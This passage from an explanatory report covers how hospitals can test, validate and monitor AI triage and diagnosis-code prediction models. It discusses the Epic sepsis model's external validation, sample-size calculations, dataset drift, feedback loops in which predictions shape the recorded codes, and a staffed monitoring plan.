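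A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. The study compared the 180 days before and after each hospital started using the tool, so the two periods covered different seasons and therefore different illnesses. Hospitals started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, which helps, but emergency care was also changing as the pandemic eased. Levin and colleagues estimated that the median length of stay fell by 19 minutes, or by 15.6 minutes after they adjusted for differences they could measure. They acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain.

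The people who studied the tool have a financial interest in it. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology, and Radiometer, a subsidiary of the Danaher Corporation, sells it. According to the 2026 disclosures, Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, who also worked on the 2025 study, are Danaher employees entitled to royalties. Taylor reports research funding from another Danaher subsidiary. These ties don't make the results wrong, but an independent trial that randomly assigned departments or time periods to use the tool would be much more convincing.

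The results also don't apply to a code predictor, because TriageGO's recommendation gives the physician no disease to anchor on and its targets don't depend on a coder. Sax's team made a similar choice. According to AHRQ, the tool being developed for the 21 Kaiser departments would predict critical illness, admission and suitability for the fast track.

### False alarms in a crowded department

Moving one patient to the front of the queue makes others wait longer. Suppose 30 patients with the same triage level are waiting, three of them seriously ill, and a room opens every ten minutes. Without a model, staff see them in order of arrival, which is unrelated to how ill they are. With a model, staff first see the patients it flags, who include two of the three seriously ill patients. The table shows average waits in minutes.

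| | The two patients it flags correctly | The patient it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 155 | 155 |
| Model with no false alarms | 15 | 165 |
| Model with nine false alarms | 60 | 210 |

With nine false alarms, the two patients the model correctly flags wait four times as long as they would with none. The patient it misses waits 55 minutes longer than without any model. Two of the model's eleven flags are correct (18%), compared with only 6% for Raita and colleagues' neural network.

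Emergency departments already assign many patients too urgent a level. Sax and colleagues counted 373,958 visits at level 2 or 3 in which the patient went home without using any resources that the ESI counts. In their 2025 paper, they warn that emergency departments would be overwhelmed if they made sure that nobody with a possible dissection or brain bleed got a level that was not urgent enough.

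A false heart attack alert barely delays other patients if the patient has an electrocardiogram and then returns to the same place in the queue. If the alert gives the patient the next free room, everyone else waits longer, including anyone whose heart attack the model missed.

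## What testing is needed before clinical use?

A code predictor that scores well on stored records has passed only the easiest of six tests. Later tests use new patients, a different hospital and messier data, and the last measures whether the tool improves care. A hospital should define failure in writing before it sees any results, because a team that has worked on a model for a long time can usually find a reason to accept a weak score.

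| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Result that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored visits, split by patient | Whether triage data predict the label better than simple rules do | Performance in other years or hospitals | No clear gain over a lookup table from complaints to codes |
| Stored visits from a later period | Whether performance survives new coding rules and a new mix of illness | Performance in other hospitals | More missed dangerous diagnoses than the preset limit, or probabilities that stay wrong after recalibration |
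| External validation | Whether the model works with other nurses, coders and patients | Whether live software supplies the same inputs | Failure on the same limits at a hospital that plans to use the model |
| Silent trial | Live accuracy, missing inputs, delays, number of alerts | What staff do with a prediction | An unexplained drop from earlier results, or more alerts than staff can answer |
| Supervised pilot | How staff read, follow and overrule predictions | Effects on rare harms | Staff repeatedly giving up correct judgements for wrong predictions |
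| Randomised or stepped trial | The effect on care and on patients | Effects years later or in very different departments | More serious delays or missed diagnoses than under usual care, or no benefit |

If a model fails, the team can repair it, but the repaired version is a new model and needs testing on data from patients the team has not already used.

### The record as it stood at triage

At every stage, the model should receive exactly the data it would have had at the moment of prediction. This is difficult because staff keep changing a record after triage. Suppose a man arrives with "heartburn", and forty minutes later his electrocardiogram shows a heart attack, so a nurse changes the complaint to "heart attack". If the database keeps only the latest entry, a model tested on it receives the diagnosis it is supposed to predict.

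In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 visits, 20 patients had a heart attack, and staff later edited the complaint for ten of them. Using the original complaints, the model finds three of the ten heart attacks in the edited group and three of the ten in the unedited group, a recall of 30%. Using the edited complaints, it finds all ten in the edited group and the same three in the other, and recall rises to 65%. Accuracy over all visits rises by only 0.7 percentage points, too little to reveal the problem.

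Late measurements can also make a very sick patient look well, for example when an oxygen reading is taken after the patient has started on oxygen.

Wu and colleagues used only data entered by the time the nurse finalised each triage record, and excluded patients who had already had a critical event by then. A hospital can do the same if its software stores the time of every entry and keeps earlier versions. The triage table in MIMIC-IV-ED has one row per stay and no timestamps, so researchers who use it can't check for edits.

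Wu and colleagues excluded 126 patients because at least one required measurement was missing. A live system has to handle such patients, so a test should include them.

Very high scores are a reason to check when the inputs were recorded. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage* reports an AUC of 0.991 for predicting critical illness in a Korean registry of 2.6 million children's visits. Scores that close to perfect are rare for triage data, though this one may be genuine.

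### Dividing the stored visits

The developers should assign patients, not visits, to the training or test data, so that nobody appears in both. Wu and colleagues went further and kept only each patient's first eligible visit, which removed 96 repeat visits. That works for a study, but a hospital also needs to know how the model performs on patients who come often, because Jarrett's team found that language models made more harmful choices about patients described as frequent visitors.

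A test set also loses its value once the team has looked at it, because every later choice may favour models that happen to suit those patients. Wu and colleagues therefore based their main results on repeated splits of 1,289 patients, not on the 553 they had already examined. Across these repetitions, one type of model came first 48% of the time, another 42%, and plain logistic regression 10%, so a single split could have ranked any of the three first.

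Testing on a later period takes little extra effort and catches some failures that random splits miss. A hospital could train on visits from 2022 to 2024 and test on all of 2025. A full year covers the influenza season and the new coding guidelines that take effect each October. But the nurses' shorthand and the physicians' testing habits probably stay similar, so a model that has learned to predict few heart attacks in older patients with fatigue would still look accurate.

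### The Epic sepsis model

A tool that predicts sepsis, not diagnosis codes, shows most clearly why external validation is needed. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted any score of 6 or more as an alert.

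| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis it identified had not received antibiotics in time, so for most of the others the alert probably gave clinicians little new information.

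The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic labeled sepsis cases. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that matters less to patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

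The code predictor has similar weaknesses. Its label is also a billing code, and the acuity level among its inputs may reflect what the nurse already suspects, just as an antibiotic order reflects what the physician suspects.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 (good) across external validations at other hospitals. One successful test elsewhere would therefore have been weak evidence that the model would work for a hospital's own patients.

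Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. It performed better than the first version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more sepsis cases than it expected.

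The second version also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and a triage tool has to work in that period. At the Michigan site, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before this version could produce a reliable score.

The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts, so the researchers had to study the new version after it went live. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

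### Do the alerts do more good than harm?

Whether 843 correct alerts justify 6,128 false ones depends on how bad each kind of error is. Decision curve analysis puts both on one scale. It uses the threshold probability *p*ₜ, the risk at which an alert is only just worth raising. Under the cost rule given earlier, *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ) equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. For *N* patients,

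net benefit = true positives / *N* − (false positives / *N*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the last factor is 0.1 and *p*ₜ is about 9%. The net benefit of the Michigan alerts is then 843 / 38,455 − (6,128 / 38,455) × 0.1, or 0.006. This is equivalent to finding 60 patients with sepsis per 10,000 stays with no false alarms.

A model's net benefit should be compared with that of alerting for nobody, which is always zero, and that of alerting for everybody, since neither policy needs a model. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 stays.

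| A miss is as bad as | Model's alerts | Alert for everybody | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | −99 | −1,204 | Alert for nobody |
| 10 false alarms | 60 | −270 | Model |
| 20 false alarms | 140 | 197 | Alert for everybody |
| 50 false alarms | 187 | 477 | Alert for everybody |

At this cutoff the model is the best choice only if a miss is between about 7 and 17 times as bad as a false alarm. If the alerts help only the 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, and every other alert counts as false, a miss would have to be more than 37 times as bad as a false alarm for the alerts to be better than no alerts.

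A full decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, and the model's cutoff normally changes with the threshold. The Michigan figures keep one cutoff, which simplifies the arithmetic but may understate the model's net benefit at very low or very high thresholds. A code predictor would need a separate curve for each dangerous diagnosis, because a needless electrocardiogram is far less of a burden than a needless CT scan. True positives should also come from reviewed charts, since codes omit diseases that clinicians missed.

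### How many patients does a test need?

To estimate a model's sensitivity for a disease, a hospital needs enough patients who have that disease. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the usual formula, which N. Buderer devised. If the expected sensitivity is 90% and the hospital wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of cases is

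1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 after rounding up

The number of visits needed is 139 divided by the share of visits with the disease. For a disease seen once in 1,000 visits, that is 139,000 visits.

The table applies this to figures from earlier sections. The last column assumes a department with about 57,000 visits a year, based on the hospital in Luzhou where Wu and colleagues worked, which recorded 229,245 emergency visits in four years.

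| Target | Share of visits | Visits needed | Time at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical outcome | 2.1% | 6,600 | 6 weeks |
| Heart attack | 0.24% | 58,000 | 1 year |
| A disease seen once in 1,000 visits | 0.1% | 139,000 | 2.4 years |
| Aortic dissection | 1 in 12,200 | 1.7 million | 30 years |

These are minimum figures. If the true sensitivity is nearer 50%, the same precision requires 385 cases. Comparing men with women requires 139 cases in each group.

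A large total sample also doesn't guarantee enough cases of each disease. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a laboratory test for many infections at once, calculated that it needed 1,383 participants, assuming that an average infection would be found in 10% of them. The researchers knew this would give them too few cases of the rarer infections, so they planned to add stored and artificial samples. Testing a model that predicts 50 diagnosis codes has the same problem with the rarer codes.

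*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends testing a prediction model on at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. With 100 cases, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 90% is about 6 percentage points. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found that simulations made for the specific model were more reliable than such rules of thumb for choosing a sample size.

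A single hospital therefore can't measure on its own how well a model finds the rarest dangerous diagnoses. A model that misses a quarter of all dissections would still have about a 6% chance of catching all of the first ten. Hospitals would have to pool their cases. The 33 departments that Alter and colleagues studied had a total of 782 dissections, which would be more than enough for this measurement.

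Pooled results can hide a hospital where the model does badly, and that hospital may have too few cases for anyone to notice. Each hospital still has enough data to check whether its inputs are complete, whether predictions for common codes are well calibrated, and how many false alarms the model produces. If neither pooled nor local data can show how often the model misses a disease, the hospital has no basis for switching on alerts for that disease.

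### Running the model without showing its output

In a silent trial, the finished model runs on live patients, but staff don't see its output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, says that besides accuracy they test whether the data are available, whether the system runs reliably, and whether predictions arrive in time to be useful. A silent trial of a code predictor might show that temperature is missing for one patient in ten, or that predictions arrive after the nurse has sent the patient to a room.

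A model that performs well on stored records can fail on live data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on stored records to 0.50 on live data, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed from the stored records. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

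A smaller drop in performance is probably more typical. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent test of a system that looks for side effects of cancer treatment in clinical notes. On the 884 notes in the test, the system scored lower than it had on stored notes, which the researchers attribute to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

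A hospital should run the trial long enough to collect the number of cases it needs, which takes about a year for heart attack. Monthly results would show whether performance is drifting. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* used monthly results in a silent trial of 1,052 admissions over six months.

The silent period is also the last chance to measure accuracy before the model's predictions can influence the diagnosis codes used to check them, as happened with the woman who had heart failure and an undetected clot.

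Many silent trials measure too little. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported scores such as AUC, but far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians established about the patient. The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. Lana Tikhomirov, one of the researchers, called the lack of guidance "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

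### Showing predictions to staff

A supervised pilot is meant to find out how people use the tool. A few trained clinicians see the predictions while a colleague reviews every case, ideally before the patient leaves. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what to examine at this stage: whether the tool is easy to use, whether clinicians follow it too readily, how often they overrule it, what happens when it makes no prediction, and whether it disrupts other work.

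*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that agreement between clinicians and the model may mean that clinicians trust the tool appropriately or too much. The team can tell these apart by measuring agreement only on visits where the prediction was wrong, and by asking physicians to write down a diagnosis before they see the model's.

If the 2023 model made predictions and errors at the rates its published scores suggest, a pilot of 600 visits would produce about 106 wrong predictions, enough to see whether physicians catch them. But the pilot would probably include only one or two heart attacks, so it would provide almost no evidence about whether the tool delays treatment for them.

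Only a trial with a comparison group can show the tool's effect. Randomising individual patients works badly, because a physician who has seen predictions for some patients may start to think differently about the others. Researchers can instead randomise whole departments, or use a stepped design. In a stepped trial with twelve departments, all begin without the tool, and one more starts using it each month, in random order. In most months some departments have the tool and others don't, so researchers can separate its effect from that of the season or a new hospital policy. The before-and-after study of TriageGO could not separate these effects.

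A trial that measures harm from diagnostic errors has to be large. If these errors seriously harm 0.3% of emergency patients, as the AHRQ review estimated, an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 0.2% takes about 39,000 visits with the tool and 39,000 without. Randomising departments rather than individual patients raises the number, because patients in the same department resemble each other. Researchers could run a smaller trial by measuring a more common outcome, such as how long stroke patients wait for a brain scan. They should also measure the waits of patients whom the model didn't flag, because its false alarms can make those patients wait longer.

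### What has been tested so far

Ashour and El-Banna reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage in October 2026. In four of them, published between 2018 and 2021, models had a pooled AUC of 0.874 for critical illness, compared with 0.740 to 0.797 for conventional triage scales. The models therefore rank patients better than the scales do, but Ashour and El-Banna found calibration reporting weak and warn that better ranking doesn't establish better outcomes or readiness for use.

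The review also projects that AI triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. These figures are calculated from assumed rates of illness and chosen thresholds, not observed, and they look optimistic. In Raita and colleagues' test set, the neural network found about 61 more critical patients per 10,000 visits than the top two ESI levels did, but it raised about 1,040 more false alarms. When a study didn't report how common critical illness was, the review usually assumed 5% to 10%, whereas Raita and colleagues found 2.1%.

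The review's only randomised trial tested remote triage, not AI. Its main evidence on AI triage in real use, a before-and-after study by Hinson and colleagues, was rated at serious risk of bias. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage*, published three months before the review, covered eight studies and found no prospective trial of a tool in use.

Research on language technology has reached much the same point. An August 2026 survey by Srirag and colleagues found no such tool in clinical use in an emergency department. Of the 46 papers it covered, 24 tested their systems on stored records and 21 on simulated or synthetic data. One collected data alongside live care, to see whether short videos taken at triage help to predict admission. Only 11 included any judgement by clinicians or other people. A code predictor would therefore start at one of the early stages in the table, with little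 experience from similar tools to draw on.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Three standards cover different parts of this work. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist, lists what a paper should report about a prediction model, including its intended use, data, time of prediction, testing, and performance. The 2023 paper by Boughorbel and colleagues predates it. A later paper that followed the checklist would fill the gaps already described, such as the missing scoring rule, and state who would use the prediction and when.

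PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study's design could make its results misleading. A paper can report everything that TRIPOD+AI asks for and still do badly here. The original PROBAST had four parts, and the code predictor raises a concern in each:

- **Participants:** the study left out every patient whose diagnosis fell outside the 50 categories.
- **Predictors:** the acuity level may reflect the nurse's suspicion, and the data don't show whether staff edited an entry later.
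- **Outcome:** the label is a billing code, and the physicians whose notes determined it had probably read the triage record.
- **Analysis:** the paper reports no calibration, and the same patient may appear in both training and test data.

Reviewers don't always apply the risk-of-bias tool equally strictly. Ashour and El-Banna rated only one of 14 prediction studies as having a low overall risk of bias, mostly because of weaknesses in the other studies' analyses, while *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage* gave that rating to six of eight. The two reviews covered largely different studies, but a hospital should read the reasons behind a rating before relying on it.

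DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI tool on real patients. For a model that predicts diagnosis codes, a report would describe who saw the predictions, what training they had, how often they followed or overruled the predictions, and every software failure and harm to a patient. It should also count the times a physician first had the right diagnosis and changed it after seeing the model's prediction.

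## How should the model be monitored once in use?

Each test before launch measures the model on the patients, staff habits and codes of one period. These keep changing after a hospital starts using the model, and the predictions begin to influence which codes staff record.

### What can change

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. With *x* for the triage record and *y* for the recorded code, the data have two parts that can change:

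*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

Staff can see a change in the mix of triage records, *p*(*x*), the same day, but they must wait until coders have assigned the codes to learn how often a given record leads to each code, *p*(*y* | *x*).

| Change | Example | Visible in triage data? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | A nearby clinic closes and more older people arrive | Yes |
| Season | Influenza brings more fever and cough | Yes, but the same cough also becomes more likely to be influenza |
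| New disease | COVID-19 | Partly, since its symptoms resemble those of older diseases |
| Triage form or wording | A menu replaces typed complaints | Yes |
| Devices | New thermometers read half a degree low | Yes, as a small step in the average |
| Testing practice | A more sensitive blood test finds milder heart attacks | No |
| Code set | A disease moves to another category | No |

The code set changes every October, and CMS also replaces the diagnosis files each April. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* reports 190 new codes, 30 deleted ones and four revised ones from October 1, 2026. Most of the new codes it lists only subdivide existing categories, so they don't affect a model that predicts three characters. But K6A, for diseases of the pelvis, is a new category. Plantar fasciitis, a common cause of heel pain, now has codes in M67, but coders used to put it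 in M72. A model trained on older visits would keep predicting M72 and be scored as wrong, although the patients had not changed.

Neither change would matter much to the 2023 model, because these categories are unlikely to be among its 50. The COVID-19 code, U07.1, would matter a great deal. It came into use in April 2020, and the Boston data end in 2019, so a model trained on them can't predict it.

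CMS and NCHS also revise the rules for choosing and ordering codes. CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026) tells the contractors who process Medicare claims to evaluate all their local checks that contain diagnosis codes, and to update and test them as needed. A hospital should likewise evaluate its code predictor, and update and test it as needed. Before each revision, a coder can list the diseases that change category, and an analyst can convert the old labels to the new categories.

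### Drift in two emergency departments

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained a model on 40,309 emergency visits in Southampton, England, to predict at triage which patients would need admission. Its AUC was 0.856 on later pre-pandemic visits and 0.826 during the pandemic. The weekly AUC did not detectably drop in the first weeks of March 2020, although patients were already behaving differently. As the pandemic went on, fewer people walked in, fewer had wounds, and the average patient was older.

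Average precision, another common score, rose during the pandemic even though the model raised more false alarms than before when the cutoff was set to find 75% of admissions. The score rose because a larger share of the patients who still came needed admission.

Monitoring AUC alone can also miss drift for years. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar model on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, from 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from the next six years. The average AUC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in the training period. But the expected calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.047, and the forecast of beds needed, almost exact in training, was off by 7.4 beds a day. A hospital that used predicted codes to plan staffing would face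 the same problem, since staffing plans depend on correct totals.

The presenting complaint changed more than any other input in Perth, and it also accounted for most of the 2023 code predictor's accuracy.

Retraining every three or six months reduced the error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds a day, with no detectable difference between the two schedules. The error still grew over the six years. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so data from after a recent change made up only a small part of the training data.

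### What staff can check before the codes arrive

*Using Real-Time Syndromic Surveillance* reports that some emergency departments finish coding within 72 hours, while others take up to two weeks. In *Registry‐Based Surveillance of Severe Acute Respiratory Infections in Norway During 2021–2024*, hospital codes were registered about five days after admission, and 67% of cases were coded within a week.

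In the meantime, a hospital can track the inputs, the missing values, the mix of predicted codes and the size of the top probabilities. It can also count how often staff overrule the model, but this count is hard to interpret alone, because a rise may mean that the model has got worse and a fall may mean that staff have stopped checking it.

The Perth team measured changes in inputs with the population stability index, which adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over all groups of patients. Values from 0.1 to 0.25 conventionally indicate a moderate change, and higher ones a large change. Suppose complaints of fever triple from 4% to 12% of visits. The index is

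0.08 × ln(0.12 / 0.04) − 0.08 × ln(0.88 / 0.96) = 0.095

This is just under the usual warning level, even though three times as many patients have a fever. An analyst should therefore also track the individual complaints linked to dangerous diagnoses.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a detector of data shifts that needs no labels. They used records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Using a rolling 14-day window, the detector compares the model's output for recent patients with its output for earlier ones and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution.

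The detector responded when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after those changes. It didn't respond when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. It detected the pandemic in the April 2020 data but not in data pooled over the whole period, so a long window can hide a short, sharp change.

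The team also let detected shifts trigger retraining, and reported that this raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model. The unchanged model's AUC would then have been at most 0.56, close to guessing, so the size of the gain is doubtful. The method would work on a code predictor's 50 probabilities, but it would miss a code revision, which changes the correct code without changing the model's output.

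The number of alerts is the easiest signal to watch. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic sepsis model around each health system's first COVID-19 case. The model raised alerts for 9% of patients a day three weeks before that case and 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study didn't measure whether the alerts were correct, and the remaining patients were sicker because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. A jump in alerts is a reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the model is wrong.

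### How long does a fall in sensitivity take to detect?

Suppose a model's sensitivity for a disease falls from 80% to 65%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 50

The time this takes depends on how common the disease is. The table assumes a department with 200 visits a day.

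| Disease | Share of visits | Cases a day | Time to 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common condition | 2% | 4 | 13 days |
| Heart attack | 0.24% | 0.48 | 104 days |
| A disease seen once in 1,000 visits | 0.1% | 0.2 | 250 days |
| Aortic dissection | 1 in 12,200 | 0.016 | More than 8 years |

Coding delays add to the time it takes to detect a decline in the model's performance. In a two-week wait for codes, the department sees another 56 patients with the common condition, and the weaker model misses about eight more of them than it used to. For the disease seen once in 1,000 visits, only about three patients arrive in that time. Faster coding therefore helps mainly with common diseases.

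Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Testing 50 codes every month at the 5% level would give about 30 a year even if nothing were wrong. Testing at the 1% level would cut that to about six, but raise the number of cases needed from 50 to 79.

Rare dangerous diagnoses produce too few cases for statistics to reveal the model's failures in a reasonable time, so clinicians also need to review individual cases. A department with 200 visits a day sees about six aortic dissections a year, few enough for two clinicians to read every chart. They should look for cases in scan reports, deaths, return visits and letters from other hospitals, as well as in the diagnosis codes. For each patient, they would establish what the model predicted, who saw the prediction, what those staff did next, and when the scan took place. If even one of these patients was sent to the fast track because the model predicted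 M54 (back pain), that is enough reason to change the software, although a single case doesn't show how sensitive the model is.

### When the prediction shapes the code

Calculating sensitivity and relying on the coded record both assume that the model does not affect what coders write. But once physicians see its output, they order different tests and find different diseases, which changes the codes.

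Suppose 100 breathless patients have a blood clot in the lung. The model flags 60 of them and misses 40. Physicians who can't see the model's output find 80% of the clots in each group. If they can see it, they test more of the flagged patients and fewer of the others.

| | Found among the 60 flagged | Found among the 40 missed | Total found | Model's measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output hidden | 48 | 32 | 80 | 48 / 80 = 60% |
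| Output shown | 57 | 20 | 77 | 57 / 77 = 74% |

Physicians find three fewer clots, yet the model appears to have improved by 14 points. Its true sensitivity is 60% in both rows.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that something similar can happen with models that predict outcomes such as survival. In their example, a medical centre wants to give fewer patients with end-stage cancer radiotherapy, and keeps it for those whom a model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model's AUC goes up.

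If a prediction prompts a treatment that works, fewer high-risk patients have the bad outcome, and the model's AUC may fall. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC alone might then withdraw a tool that was saving lives. Calibration doesn't solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that stays well calibrated before and after its introduction either changed no treatment decisions or changed them only where the treatment made no difference.

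Their proofs cover a simple case, with two groups of patients and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody. A code predictor also differs because the clot is already there at triage, and the prediction changes only whether somebody finds it. The harm is therefore harder to see than a death from cancer, as with the woman whose undetected clot was coded as heart failure.

Retraining can make this worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer an artificial lung to anyone below 10%, so these patients die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. A code predictor retrained on the second row of the table would learn from 20 clots instead of 32 among the patients it had failed to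 flag. It would rate similar patients as lower risk, and physicians might test even fewer of them.

The gains from retraining in Perth and Toronto were measured in simulations on stored records, using models that had never influenced anyone's care. Retraining a model that staff already follow may help less.

### Measuring the model without its influence

The most direct remedy is to keep withholding the model's output for some patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing a random group of patients for whom no score is calculated, and retraining only on them. Using patients who had a score but no treatment isn't enough, because the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them.

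Those patients lose any benefit from the model, and the researchers concede that this looks ethically "tenuous". They argue that the alternatives are worse because an outdated or biased score harms everyone who receives one. Under their assumptions, the total cost grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times as large has only four times the total cost. A large hospital network could therefore maintain such a group of patients at a lower cost per patient than a single hospital.

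An emergency department would do better to hide the model's predictions for whole days, because mixing patients with and without predictions on one shift works badly, as it does in a trial. If the hospital hid them on one day in ten, chosen at random, it would take about 125 days to collect 50 cases from the hidden days of a disease seen in 2% of visits. For a disease seen in 0.1% of visits, it would take nearly seven years. The hospital can therefore use hidden days to check the model on common diseases, but case review remains the main safeguard for rare ones.

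Hidden days can also reveal whether the predictions change care. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, detect such effects by assigning predictions at random and comparing what follows. A hospital couldn't show staff random diagnoses, but it can compare randomly chosen days with and without the output. If *s* is the sum of the two rates and *d* the difference between them, their formula for the number of patients in each group is

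*N* = 3.841 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

In the study of breathless veterans, clot testing dropped from 13.4% to 8.8%. A hospital would need about 360 patients in each group for an even chance of detecting a drop that large, and about 5,300 for an even chance of detecting the study's difference in clots diagnosed that day (0.23% against 0.08%). An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many patients. A hospital can therefore detect changes in test orders long before changes in diagnoses, and should track those orders for the complaints that matter most.

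Hiding the model's output at whole sites gives a stronger comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial that randomises groups of caregivers the best evidence of safety, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Balcarcel and colleagues also discuss models that estimate what would happen to a patient under each treatment. These avoid some of the feedback, but they need data from randomised trials or strong assumptions about why past patients received the care they did.

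### A monitoring plan

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. An interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, describes a lack of anyone clearly in charge of monitoring. The plan should therefore name the people responsible and set limits before the model goes live. The limits below are starting points for a hospital to adjust.

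| When | Who | What they check | What triggers suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the time | Software that alerts the charge nurse | Missing inputs, late predictions | Faulty inputs in more than 10 of the last 100 visits |
| Weekly | Data analyst | Complaints, predicted codes, alerts, overrides | Alerts at 1.5 times their usual share of visits, unless a physician can explain it within a day |
| Monthly | Emergency physician, triage nurse, analyst | Test orders, sensitivity and calibration, with separate results by age, sex and language | Sensitivity below the agreed limit at the 1% level |
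| After each dangerous diagnosis, unexpected death or return visit that ends in admission | Two clinicians who didn't treat the patient | The prediction, what staff did with it, any delay | One serious delay to which the prediction contributed |
| Before each code revision | Coder and analyst | Diseases that change category | An affected category that nobody has translated |

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, recommends agreeing in advance on targets, responsibilities and rules for suspending a model. It describes its recommendations as propositions, not as a validated checklist.

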